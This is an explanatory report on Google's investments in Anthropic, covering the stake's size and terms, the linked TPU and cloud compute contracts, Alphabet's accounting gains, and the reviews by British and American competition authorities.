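# Google's investments in Anthropic

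## What has Google invested in Anthropic, and what does it own?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that seven co-founders started in 2021. It develops the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document it had to file before selling shares to the public. Google, which belongs to Alphabet and sells a rival family of models called Gemini, agreed to its first investment in Anthropic in late 2022. By November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, Google had invested about $33 billion and owned 13.4% of the company, with no voting rights.

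Google's cloud division, Google Cloud, rents computing power and software to Anthropic and other organisations. Alphabet (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that the division had $24.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that came from selling systems built on tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for training and running AI models.

AI companies need investors of this size mainly to pay for chips. Developers train a language model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, which occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering customers' requests takes more chips, and developers have to reserve all this capacity well before customers pay for it. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) puts the commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026 at about $70.7 billion.

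A tranche is one instalment of a larger investment, which the investor sometimes pays only when the company meets a condition. A convertible note is a loan that can convert into shares of the borrowing company at an agreed price. Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to other people. For example, someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10%, but if the company sells 25 new shares to others, that person's stake falls to 8% (10 of 125). The stake may still be worth more than before, because the company now has the buyers' cash and a higher price per share.

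### The first stake

Google agreed in late 2022 to pay about $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic, and the Financial Times reported the deal in February 2023. Those terms would value Anthropic at about $3 billion. Press reports at the time gave a valuation of about $5 billion, at which $300 million would buy only 6%.

It is often unclear whether a valuation includes the new investor's cash, but here that could change the total by only $300 million, far too little to explain the gap. Timing is a more plausible explanation. Google settled its terms at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, at the end of November 2022, and a figure that circulated in early 2023 would reflect investors' much greater enthusiasm for such companies by then. The "10%" may also have been rounded up generously, or Google may have bought on better terms than other investors. The reported numbers are not enough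 to determine which explanation is right.

### Notes, shares and a ceiling

In October 2023 Google committed up to $2 billion more, which press reports split into $500 million at once and $1.5 billion over time. The best evidence of how the investment was structured comes from filings that Anthropic submitted in an antitrust case against Google, which the New York Times reported in March 2025 in *Inside Google's Investment in the A.I. Start-Up Anthropic*. According to the filings, Google was to pay $750 million in September 2025 through a convertible note that the two companies had agreed in 2023. At least part of the 2023 commitment therefore seems to have been a loan that could become shares. Because $750 million is half of $1.5 billion, the later money may have been split into two equal payments, though this is inferred only from the amounts. The form of the first $500 million is less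 clear.

Google invested again in January 2025. THE Journal's *Google Reportedly Investing $1 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic* (2025), citing the Financial Times, put the investment at more than $1 billion and Google's total at around $3 billion. In March, The New York Times put the total at more than $3 billion. The reported sums ($300 million, $2 billion and $1 billion) add up to $3.3 billion, but if $750 million was still to come in September, Google had paid only about $2.55 billion, less than either reported total. Either the January payment was well above $1 billion, or the press counted promised money as paid, or the $750 million was in addition to the $2 billion.

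Court filings reported by the New York Times showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Investors commonly use observers, who can sit in on a board's discussions without voting, to stay informed.

Data Center Dynamics repeated all of these terms, but it relied on the same newspaper report, so it is not an independent check. Fortune (2026) still reported a stake of about 14% and the 15% cap in June 2026, also based on the court documents. The listing papers are a separate source, and they confirm that Google has no votes. They are also consistent with Google having no board seat, since a shareholder without votes cannot elect a director. The 2025 filings remain the main evidence for the size of the cap and the lack of an observer. There is good reason to believe them, because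 Anthropic itself submitted them to a federal court.

The 15% ceiling also helps explain the preference for convertible notes. A note doesn't add to Google's shareholding until it converts, so Google could supply cash this way without moving closer to the ceiling.

### The $40 billion deal of April 2026

In April 2026, Google agreed to invest far more in Anthropic than it had before. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reported a cash investment of $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, with up to $30 billion more to follow depending on Anthropic's performance. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) examined the contracts that Anthropic published with its listing papers and found that Google could tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets, as American rules allow for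 terms that a company treats as confidential and not material.

Alphabet's June filing describes a commitment to fund "a private company", which it does not name in that passage, in several tranches as the company reaches "specified operational and financial milestones through 2030". Each tranche can take the form of notes or shares. The commitment's size and timing match the Anthropic deal, and Alphabet's accounts showed no such commitment at the end of 2025.

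On 30 June 2026, $20 billion of the April deal's conditional money was still outstanding. It had started at $30 billion, so Google had apparently paid the first $10 billion of it within about ten weeks. This fits the $19.2 billion rise in the original cost of Alphabet's private shareholdings in the first half of the year, which is close to the $20 billion that Google would have paid Anthropic by then. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also puts Google's total before the listing at about $23 billion, close to the $23.3 billion given by adding two payments of $10 billion to the earlier $3.3 billion. That match also suggests that the $750 million note was part of the 2023 commitment.

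Alphabet has to estimate the value of its promise to pay the remaining tranches, and at the end of June it recorded that promise as a $457 million liability. This means it expected to give up slightly more under those tranches than it would get back. The liability was about 2% of the $20 billion commitment.

### The share purchase at the listing

Anthropic's listing papers gave Google the option to buy shares at the same price as the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), each dollar Google spent this way, up to $10 billion, would reduce the conditional money still available by a dollar.

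Google took up the option in full. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 313,253,007 shares at $83 each, for about $26 billion, to seven companies: Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. This was a private placement, a sale of shares directly to chosen buyers, alongside the public offering. Google bought about 120 million of the shares for about $10 billion.

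Zinner points out that the purchase gave Anthropic money it would otherwise have had to meet conditions to receive. It did not increase Google's overall commitment. The $40 billion committed in April now consists of $10 billion at signing, $10 billion from the first conditional draw, $10 billion at the listing and $10 billion that Anthropic can still obtain if it meets the milestones.

The agreement also covers the possibility that $10 billion of shares would take Google over a contractual ownership threshold. In that case, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Google receives fewer shares and a "rollover note" makes up the difference. For example, if the threshold had left room for only $8 billion of shares, Google would still have paid Anthropic $10 billion, but would have received $8 billion of shares and a $2 billion note.

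The note seems to have gone unused, since both Lichtenberg and Zinner treat the whole $10 billion as a purchase of shares. If the threshold is the 15% given in the court filings, Google, at 13.4%, could have bought about 200 million more shares before reaching it.

| Date | Amount | Instrument | Valuation of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | About $300 million | Stake of roughly 10% | $3 billion implied; about $5 billion in the press |
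| October 2023 | Up to $2 billion | Convertible note for at least $750 million, apparently | – |
| January 2025 | More than $1 billion | – | – |
| April 2026 | $10 billion | Cash investment | $350 billion |
| By 30 June 2026 | $10 billion | First draw on the conditional $30 billion, as notes or shares | – |
| November 2026 | About $10 billion | Class N shares at $83 | About $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding |
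| Until 2030 | Up to $10 billion still to come | Notes or shares, on milestones | – |

### What the holding consists of

All of Google's shares are Class N stock, which Anthropic created mainly for its strategic business partners. A Class N share has the same economic rights as an ordinary Class A share, the kind the public can buy, but carries no vote except where the law requires one. It generally converts into a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Google can sell at roughly the full market price. The founders and a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, control the company.

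Lichtenberg, citing the final prospectus, puts Google's holding at 1.77 billion shares. At the listing price of $83, they were worth about $147 billion. Google had paid about $33 billion for them, so its paper gain was about $114 billion. The gain came from the older shares, because the 120 million that Google bought at the listing were worth exactly what it had just paid. Google had paid about $23 billion for the other 1.65 billion shares, or roughly $14 each. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, their second day of trading, which raised the value of the holding to about $157 billion.

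Google's 13.4% stake is its portion of the about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the private placement. That total excludes 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale exercised an option to buy. Including them lowers Google's stake by about 0.15 of a percentage point.

Press reports also give an earlier figure of 13.7%, from the preliminary filing, which assumed a price of $74 a share and a smaller offering. At that price, Google's $10 billion would have bought 135 million shares. Google's percentage fell because the final price was higher, so it got fewer shares, and because Anthropic sold more shares to the public than planned.

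Google's stake looks smaller still on a broader share count. Fortune put Anthropic's value at the listing at $1.5 trillion, which at $83 a share means about 18 billion shares, nearly 5 billion more than were outstanding. Google owns just under 10% of that larger total. The extra shares are presumably ones that Anthropic may yet have to issue to employees and holders of convertible notes. Lichtenberg reports that converting all of Amazon's notes would raise its holding from 1.94 billion shares to about 3.48 billion. Those 1.5 billion new shares alone would cut Google's stake in the outstanding stock to about 12%, if Google bought no more in the meantime.

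### Why the percentage hardly moved

Between the first investment and the listing, the total Google had invested in Anthropic grew from $300 million to $33 billion, and its share of the company rose from roughly 10% to 13.4%.

Google's later, larger investments bought smaller stakes mostly because Anthropic's valuation had risen. An investor's new stake is roughly the sum invested divided by the value of the company. In 2022, Google's $300 million bought about 10%, which implies a valuation of about $3 billion. In April 2026, $10 billion bought a little under 3% at a valuation of $350 billion. At the listing, another $10 billion bought 0.9% of the outstanding shares.

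Google could invest this much and stay under the 15% ceiling only because Anthropic was selling so many shares to others. Without dilution, the 14% Google held in March 2025, the roughly 3% from April 2026 and the 0.9% from November would add up to nearly 18%. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so the investors in that round received about 6.7% of the company. A holder with 14% who took no part would have fallen to about 13.1%. The listing and the private placement then added nearly 1.3 billion new shares, not counting the banks' extra shares, and would have reduced the same holder's stake to about 11.8%. Google therefore had to keep buying shares to maintain its percentage.

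### The gain in Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet began reporting profits on its Anthropic stake long before it could sell the shares on an exchange. It keeps most private holdings on its books at cost until a transaction in the same or similar shares sets a new price, then records the whole change at once. Alphabet's profit could therefore jump each time Anthropic sold shares to new investors at a higher price.

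Fortune (2026) reported that about $28.7 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026 came from revaluing stakes in private companies, primarily Anthropic. In the second quarter, Alphabet recorded a gain of $99.0 billion before tax on all its equity securities, bringing the six-month total to $135.9 billion. Fortune (2026) calculated in July that the second-quarter gain accounted for $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share. It named Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX as the main sources but could not determine how much each contributed.

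By the end of June, Alphabet had booked a gain of at most $85.7 billion on Anthropic. That figure is the total of its upward revaluations, across all years, of every private company it still valued by this method. It excludes SpaceX, which was already listed. Anthropic probably accounted for most of the total, since Alphabet describes these holdings in its filing as consisting primarily of an investment in one private company.

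Lichtenberg writes that Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. A gain of that size on Anthropic cannot come from the June accounts. The figure may refer to a later date, and it is close to the $114 billion implied by the listing price.

Such gains can reverse. In the third quarter Alphabet had a net loss of $8.66 billion on its equity securities, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Net income fell by 24%, although operating income rose by 30%. The loss covers the whole portfolio, including about $94 billion of SpaceX shares that Alphabet held at the end of June and now had to value at their market price.

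## How is the investment tied to Google's chips and cloud?

Google supplies Anthropic with computing power as well as capital, and both arrangements became public in the same week. On 3 February 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced that Anthropic had selected it as its "preferred cloud provider". Google planned to build large clusters of TPUs and graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell for AI work, and Anthropic would train and run its models on these clusters. Anthropic said in its own statement that the two companies would develop computing systems together. Google's announcement did not mention the roughly $300 million it had invested a few months earlier.

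### The dispute over the first $300 million

The Financial Times broke the news of the investment in *Google invests $300mn in artificial intelligence start-up Anthropic* (2023). Three people familiar with the deal told the newspaper that it required Anthropic to spend the money on computing from Google's cloud division. That division made the investment, partly to catch up with Microsoft, which had gained a lead in AI through its work with OpenAI.

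The Verge's *Google invested $300 million in AI firm founded by former OpenAI researchers* (2023) made the same claim until the editors corrected the story on 4 February. They wrote that the investment did not require Anthropic to use Google's cloud and that the cloud agreement was a separate deal. They did not say how they learned this.

Both accounts may be partly right, because companies can sign separate contracts as parts of one bargain. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the relationship in 2024 and, in its *Full text decision*, treated the shares, the convertible notes, the supply of computing and the sale of Claude through Google as parts of a single partnership. In October 2022, at about the time Google agreed to invest, the two companies signed the first version of a side letter containing some of the terms.

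The CMA also found that the computing agreement was non-exclusive, so Anthropic could buy from other suppliers. Google had already said so in July 2024, in a statement included in ABC News' *Google's partnership with AI startup Anthropic faces scrutiny from UK competition watchdog* (2024). A non-exclusive agreement could still include the requirement that the Financial Times described, because Anthropic could have promised to spend $300 million with Google and remained free to spend the rest of its money elsewhere. *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives* (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic also agreed to use Google's cloud in return for the $2 billion investment of October 2023.

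The evidence of a link is better for 2026. Anthropic and Google signed both their new investment agreement and their main computing contract in March, a month before the investment agreement became public. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that the remaining conditional money depends on the revenue targets and on conditions under "certain third-party compute agreements". Zinner doesn't identify those agreements, so they may or may not be for Google's chips.

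### Buying chips by the gigawatt

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to a much larger supply of TPUs. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) describes access to up to one million of the chips, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, with "well over a gigawatt" of capacity due in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) said Anthropic chose the chips because of their performance for the price, their efficiency and its existing experience with them.

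A gigawatt is a billion watts of power. Companies describe very large computing sites by the electricity they can draw, because power is often harder to obtain than chips. One gigawatt would supply about 770,000 American homes, based on TechInformed's comparison of 26 gigawatts to the usage of roughly 20 million homes. Industry estimates put the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at about $50 billion. The unit doesn't directly measure how much work the chips do, and a gigawatt of newer chips will usually do more calculation than a gigawatt of older ones.

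Two more agreements followed in April 2026. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for Google, for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Broadcom later put the figure at 3.5 gigawatts, according to TechCrunch's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic in cash and compute* (2026). Google's new investment then came with another five gigawatts, spread over five years. At $50 billion a gigawatt, those five would cost about $250 billion to build, more than six times the $40 billion Google was offering to invest.

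### A minimum bill of $121.3 billion

These announcements described how much capacity Anthropic could use, but not how much it had to pay for. The listing papers gave the first firm figure. Lichtenberg reports that in the final prospectus, Anthropic promises to pay Google a minimum of about $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, however little of the capacity it uses. The first public version of the filing, a few weeks earlier, put the minimum at $114.5 billion. The companies amended the contract through October, which probably explains the increase.

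If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it has to pay Google the difference, subject to some adjustments. For example, if it bought only $100 billion of computing over the whole period, it would owe roughly another $21.3 billion. Anthropic can leave the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Google also has to deliver the computing, and Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that such commitments become revenue only as the supplier builds the capacity and hands it over.

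Spread evenly, the minimum is $16.5 billion to $16.7 billion a year, depending on whether one counts both the first and last months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding it Up* that this is about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. It is about a sixth of Google Cloud's revenue at its rate in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Google is only one of those suppliers, and the final sum depends on prices and on how much capacity arrives. Anthropic therefore left the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments.

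Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), citing The Information, had earlier put the commitment above the minimum, at $200 billion over five years, or more than 40% of the future business that Google's cloud customers had contracted for. Zinner could not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements. The larger one might include some capacity planned for 2028 to 2031, or spending that Anthropic expected but had not guaranteed.

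### Is the financing circular?

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) calls Anthropic's relationships with its big suppliers circular, a common criticism of AI deals. In a purely circular deal, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in a customer with no other income, and the customer would spend it all on that company's cloud. The cloud company would then report $10 billion in sales and own shares in a business that seems to be growing, although no outsider has paid for anything.

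Google's first investment was the most closely tied to its chips and cloud, if the Financial Times was right about the terms. At the time, Anthropic had little income from customers because it had not yet released Claude to the public, but it had already raised more than $700 million from other investors.

The later sums fit less well with the charge that Google is funding its own sales. Google has invested about $33 billion, and Anthropic has promised to pay it at least $121.3 billion. Google's money could therefore cover only a little over a quarter of the bill, and Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere. The timing is less favourable to Anthropic's side, because about $30 billion of Google's money arrived in 2026, enough for nearly two years of payments at the average rate. Cash is interchangeable, so nobody can show whether Google's dollars paid Google's early invoices.

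Whether Anthropic could pay without Google's money matters more, and its position has changed quickly. In the first half of 2025, Zinner reports, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors were covering at least half of that cost. A year later the cost was 55% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and computing costs of $9.86 billion. That quarter's revenue was about as large as a full year of minimum payments to Google.

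Anthropic also held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its public offering in November raised another $81.3 billion. Google supplied some of the September cash, but the total is several times what Google has invested in Anthropic.

The criticism is stronger when applied to the suppliers as a group. Anthropic has roughly $70 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Unless revenue keeps growing, Anthropic will have to use investors' cash to pay some of those bills, and many of its investors are also suppliers. Amazon has invested $18 billion. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of rent on equipment it leases to Anthropic. Rijo found that Anthropic can never take this money as cash and that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds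 to the debt. This arrangement is much closer to the circular model than Google's cash purchases of shares. Some of Anthropic's revenue also comes from its investors, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use or products.

If demand for Claude holds up, most of what Anthropic will pay Google should come from customers and other investors. If demand falls, Google's stake in Anthropic could lose value, and Anthropic might struggle to pay the minimum its contract requires.

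Each company had good commercial reasons to accept this. Anthropic gets cash and a reserved supply of scarce chips. Google gets a large, committed cloud customer that demonstrates its hardware to others. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2025) presents the October 2025 agreement as part of Google's effort to sell outside companies TPUs as an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. The Next Web was harsher, calling the 2026 investment an admission that "Gemini alone is not enough". The investment can also be read as a hedge, because Google earns something from Claude's sales even when Claude wins customers from Gemini.

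### How Google sells Claude

Google earns some of that money through its cloud marketplace. Google Cloud customers can use Claude through Vertex AI, Google's service for building with AI models, and pay for it through their existing accounts. Amazon and Microsoft offer Claude in similar ways. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Anthropic contracts directly with the customer and pays the cloud company a fee.

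Lichtenberg reports that these channels accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The share may have passed its peak. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48% for the first half of the year, which implies about 40% in the third quarter. Sales through the marketplaces in that quarter were still about $6.8 billion.

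Anthropic has published only a combined figure for the three companies, so Google's share is unknown. The size of Google's fee is also unclear, but the three companies together appear to keep a substantial cut. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's fees to them rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so the fees must have totaled at least that much, or about a third of the roughly $7.8 billion in marketplace sales for the period.

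The marketplaces also give Google information about Anthropic's business. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms on their platforms. They may also learn about its operations and computing needs, which could help them compete with Claude.

### Chips from Amazon, Nvidia and others

Anthropic limits its dependence on Google mainly by running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD as well as Google's TPUs. When it announced the April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic still called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Anthropic's own software assigns each job to suitable chips, and the company manages the whole supply as what it calls a "single, fungible pool". Forlini reports that this software took years of investment to build.

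| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
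| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Google's minimum is the largest of the three cloud contracts, but only about 14% of the $895.4 billion that Sean counts in computing and infrastructure commitments. Anthropic is also preparing data centres under its Anthropic Direct programme, in which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic expects the programme to provide a growing share of its capacity.

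These alternatives would help most if Google raised its prices or gave its own models priority when chips were short, a risk that Anthropic describes in its prospectus. They would help less in a sudden dispute, because suppliers sell capacity years ahead and Anthropic could not quickly replace several gigawatts. Moving work from TPUs to other chips would also save little money while the minimum applied, because Anthropic would have to pay Google for the unused capacity as well as the new supplier. Anthropic's reliance on Google's chip designs also extends beyond its Google Cloud contract, because other companies will supply some of the TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031.

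## What did competition authorities do about the stake?

Google owns part of Anthropic, competes with it, supplies its computing and sells its products. This combination drew the attention of competition authorities in Britain and the United States. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in November 2024 that it had no power to review the partnership. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the partnership and published a report in January 2025 without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments but dropped the demand in March 2025, and Google kept its shares throughout.

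### The British merger inquiry

The CMA can send a deal for an in-depth investigation only if it is a "relevant merger situation" under the Enterprise Act 2002. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists the conditions:

- The two companies must "cease to be distinct", which means that they come under common ownership or control.
- The company receiving the investment must have more than £70 million of turnover in the UK, or the deal must meet a "share of supply" test. Broadly, the two companies must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.
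- If the deal is already complete, the CMA must act within four months of its completion or of learning the important facts, whichever is later.

Two companies can cease to be distinct even when one buys only a minority of the other's shares. The investor only needs material influence, the lowest level of control in British merger law. An investor has material influence if it can affect how the other company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals. For example, an investor with just over 25% of the votes can block resolutions that need a 75% majority. A lender could also have material influence over a company that depended on its loans, if it could threaten to withdraw them unless the company changed course.

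In April 2024, while looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the CMA learned that Google had negotiated special rights in its side letter. The CMA invited comments on Google's partnership from 30 July, opened a formal inquiry on 24 October and announced its decision on 19 November, according to the timetable in its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

Google's shares were weak evidence of influence over Anthropic, because Google had no votes or board seat and its notes could convert only into more non-voting shares. Anthropic also told the CMA that, as far as it knew, none of the trustees who help choose its directors had ever worked for Google.

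The side letter was a more plausible source of influence. It gave Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such rights could in principle help an investor shape a company's policy, but thought this unlikely here because other investors had the same or similar rights and their interests might differ from Google's. It also found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests.

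The CMA removed those other investors' names from the published text. If Amazon was one of them, it may have done little to limit Google's influence. Like Google, Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, sells Claude and develops rival models, so the two companies would often have wanted the same things.

The CMA found that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its computing contracts to avoid depending on one supplier. Amazon was its primary cloud provider in 2023, customers could buy Claude through Amazon or directly from Anthropic, and Anthropic was still raising money from a range of investors. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical. The agreements also did not let Google block Anthropic's plans by withholding consent.

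The CMA therefore concluded that Google and Anthropic had not ceased to be distinct, which ended the inquiry. Anthropic's UK turnover was also below £70 million, but the inquiry could still have continued under the alternative share-of-supply test. The CMA noted that Gemini and Claude were two of the world's leading model families, but did not decide whether that test was met.

The CMA had closed its inquiry into Amazon's stake two months earlier on different grounds. Anthropic's turnover was too low, and Amazon and Anthropic together did not have 25% of any British market, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*.

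The CMA never assessed whether the partnership harmed competition, because it decided that the arrangement "in its current form" was outside its powers. TechRepublic's headline therefore overstates the Google decision. Outsiders can check only part of the CMA's reasoning, because the published text omits the size of Google's stake, two of the three rights that the CMA listed from the side letter, and one factor that it considered when assessing Google's influence as a shareholder.

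### The FTC's study

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. It asked for the agreements, the companies' reasons for making them, and details of how much influence the investors had over decisions such as product launches and prices. The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to provide documents and answer questions for a study, even if it has no specific law-enforcement purpose.

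FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They also noted that France's competition authority had opened an inquiry into generative AI in February 2024 that included Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic.

The law protects the companies' confidential information, so the staff removed names from most of what they learned from internal documents. Many of their findings concern "at least one" partnership, which may not be Google's.

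Most of what the staff reported about Google and Anthropic by name came from the press. They reported that Google had invested $2.55 billion and that Anthropic had committed to spend more than that, at least $3 billion, on Google's cloud. The investment figure combines the $2 billion commitment of October 2023 with $550 million that, according to the Wall Street Journal, Google had invested earlier that year. The $550 million is $250 million more than the stake that became public in February 2023, so Google may have made another purchase between February and October.

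The staff said that the cloud companies generally received shares in the developers or rights to their profits. The developers generally had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". The staff cautioned that not every term they described applied to every partnership.

The anonymous findings are more detailed:

- At least one cloud company received advance notice of its partner's important decisions.
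- At least one agreement effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model itself before it was available on the investor's cloud.
- One cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends.
- At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.
- At least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the other company, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

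Any of these could involve Google, but the published text doesn't identify the companies. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and the British regulator, the CMA, confirmed in its decision that Google had such a right.

The staff also found evidence relevant to the dispute over whether Google's first investment required Anthropic to buy computing from Google. At least one cloud company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate, and that different teams had negotiated them. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company put a large cloud commitment first on its list of reasons for a partnership. This evidence makes the Financial Times' account of Google's first deal more plausible, but does not confirm it.

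In the last part of their report, the staff considered how the partnerships might affect competition. All three investors develop their own models and could use what they learn from a partner to improve them. A company that runs a service such as Vertex AI can also see which models its customers use. The staff also suggested that cloud companies might limit other developers' access to scarce computing power to favour their partners.

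Developers could also find it expensive to switch suppliers. A promise to spend billions with one cloud company leaves less money for its competitors, and engineers have to rewrite software that works directly with one type of chip before it can run on another. At the time, customers could use Google's TPUs only through Google's cloud, so a developer that relied on them would have had to change both its chips and its cloud. The staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership.

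Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to its discussion of future effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson called this discussion speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The objection has some force, since the staff themselves wrote that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the scope of the study. It applies much less to the contract terms, which the staff could read in the companies' own documents, and Ferguson agreed that this material was valuable.

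Three days later, Ferguson replaced Lina Khan as the agency's chair. Khan had opened the study and, when the FTC announced the results, warned that such partnerships could lock developers in and expose sensitive information. Lichtenberg reports that in November 2026 Khan told Axios that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Khan no longer spoke for the FTC, and the study had not tested whether the conflicts harmed competition. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has conflicts of interest with Amazon, Google and Microsoft that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

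### The search monopoly case

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over its search business in 2020, before Anthropic existed. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken antitrust law. Google had arranged to be the default search engine on Apple's and Mozilla's browsers and on Android devices, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*.

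Anthropic became involved because of the remedy. In a monopoly case, a court can go beyond banning the illegal conduct and try to restore competition. People now ask chatbots many questions they would once have typed into a search engine, so AI companies could become serious competitors to Google Search. The plaintiffs worried that Google would extend its dominance to AI, and owning part of a potential rival could help it do so. They did not need to prove that the investment in Anthropic was itself illegal. The court's findings against Google, which the Department of Justice summarises in the text of a final judgment, concern search services and the text advertisements shown with search results.

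In November 2024 the plaintiffs proposed forcing Google to sell its interests in other companies' AI products that could enter the search market. Anthropic told the court in February 2025 that this would harm both Anthropic and competition more broadly (Vasant, 2025, *Anthropic aims to intervene in Google search trial*). It asked to submit a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets an outsider offer arguments without becoming a party to the case, and written testimony from co-founder Tom Brown. The plaintiffs accepted the brief but opposed the testimony (MediaPost, *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*).

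Anthropic's argument about competition was reasonable, although it also had an obvious interest in keeping a rich investor. Google would have had to find buyers for a large block of shares in a private company, which could have lowered the price Anthropic got for new shares. Anthropic would also have lost a source of money while competing with much larger companies, including Google. A well-funded Anthropic with Google as a non-voting shareholder might have done more to create competition for Google Search than a poorer one without it. But the plaintiffs had reason to worry that Anthropic would avoid challenging a company whose money it needed.

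On 7 March 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) told the court that the plaintiffs no longer wanted to force Google to sell its AI investments and would instead ask for advance notice of future ones. They explained that barring Google from such investments could "cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025). They still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser.

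The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 already requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions. But the requirement generally applies to voting shares, so an investor can buy a large non-voting stake without filing. An advance notice requirement would have closed this gap for Google's AI deals.

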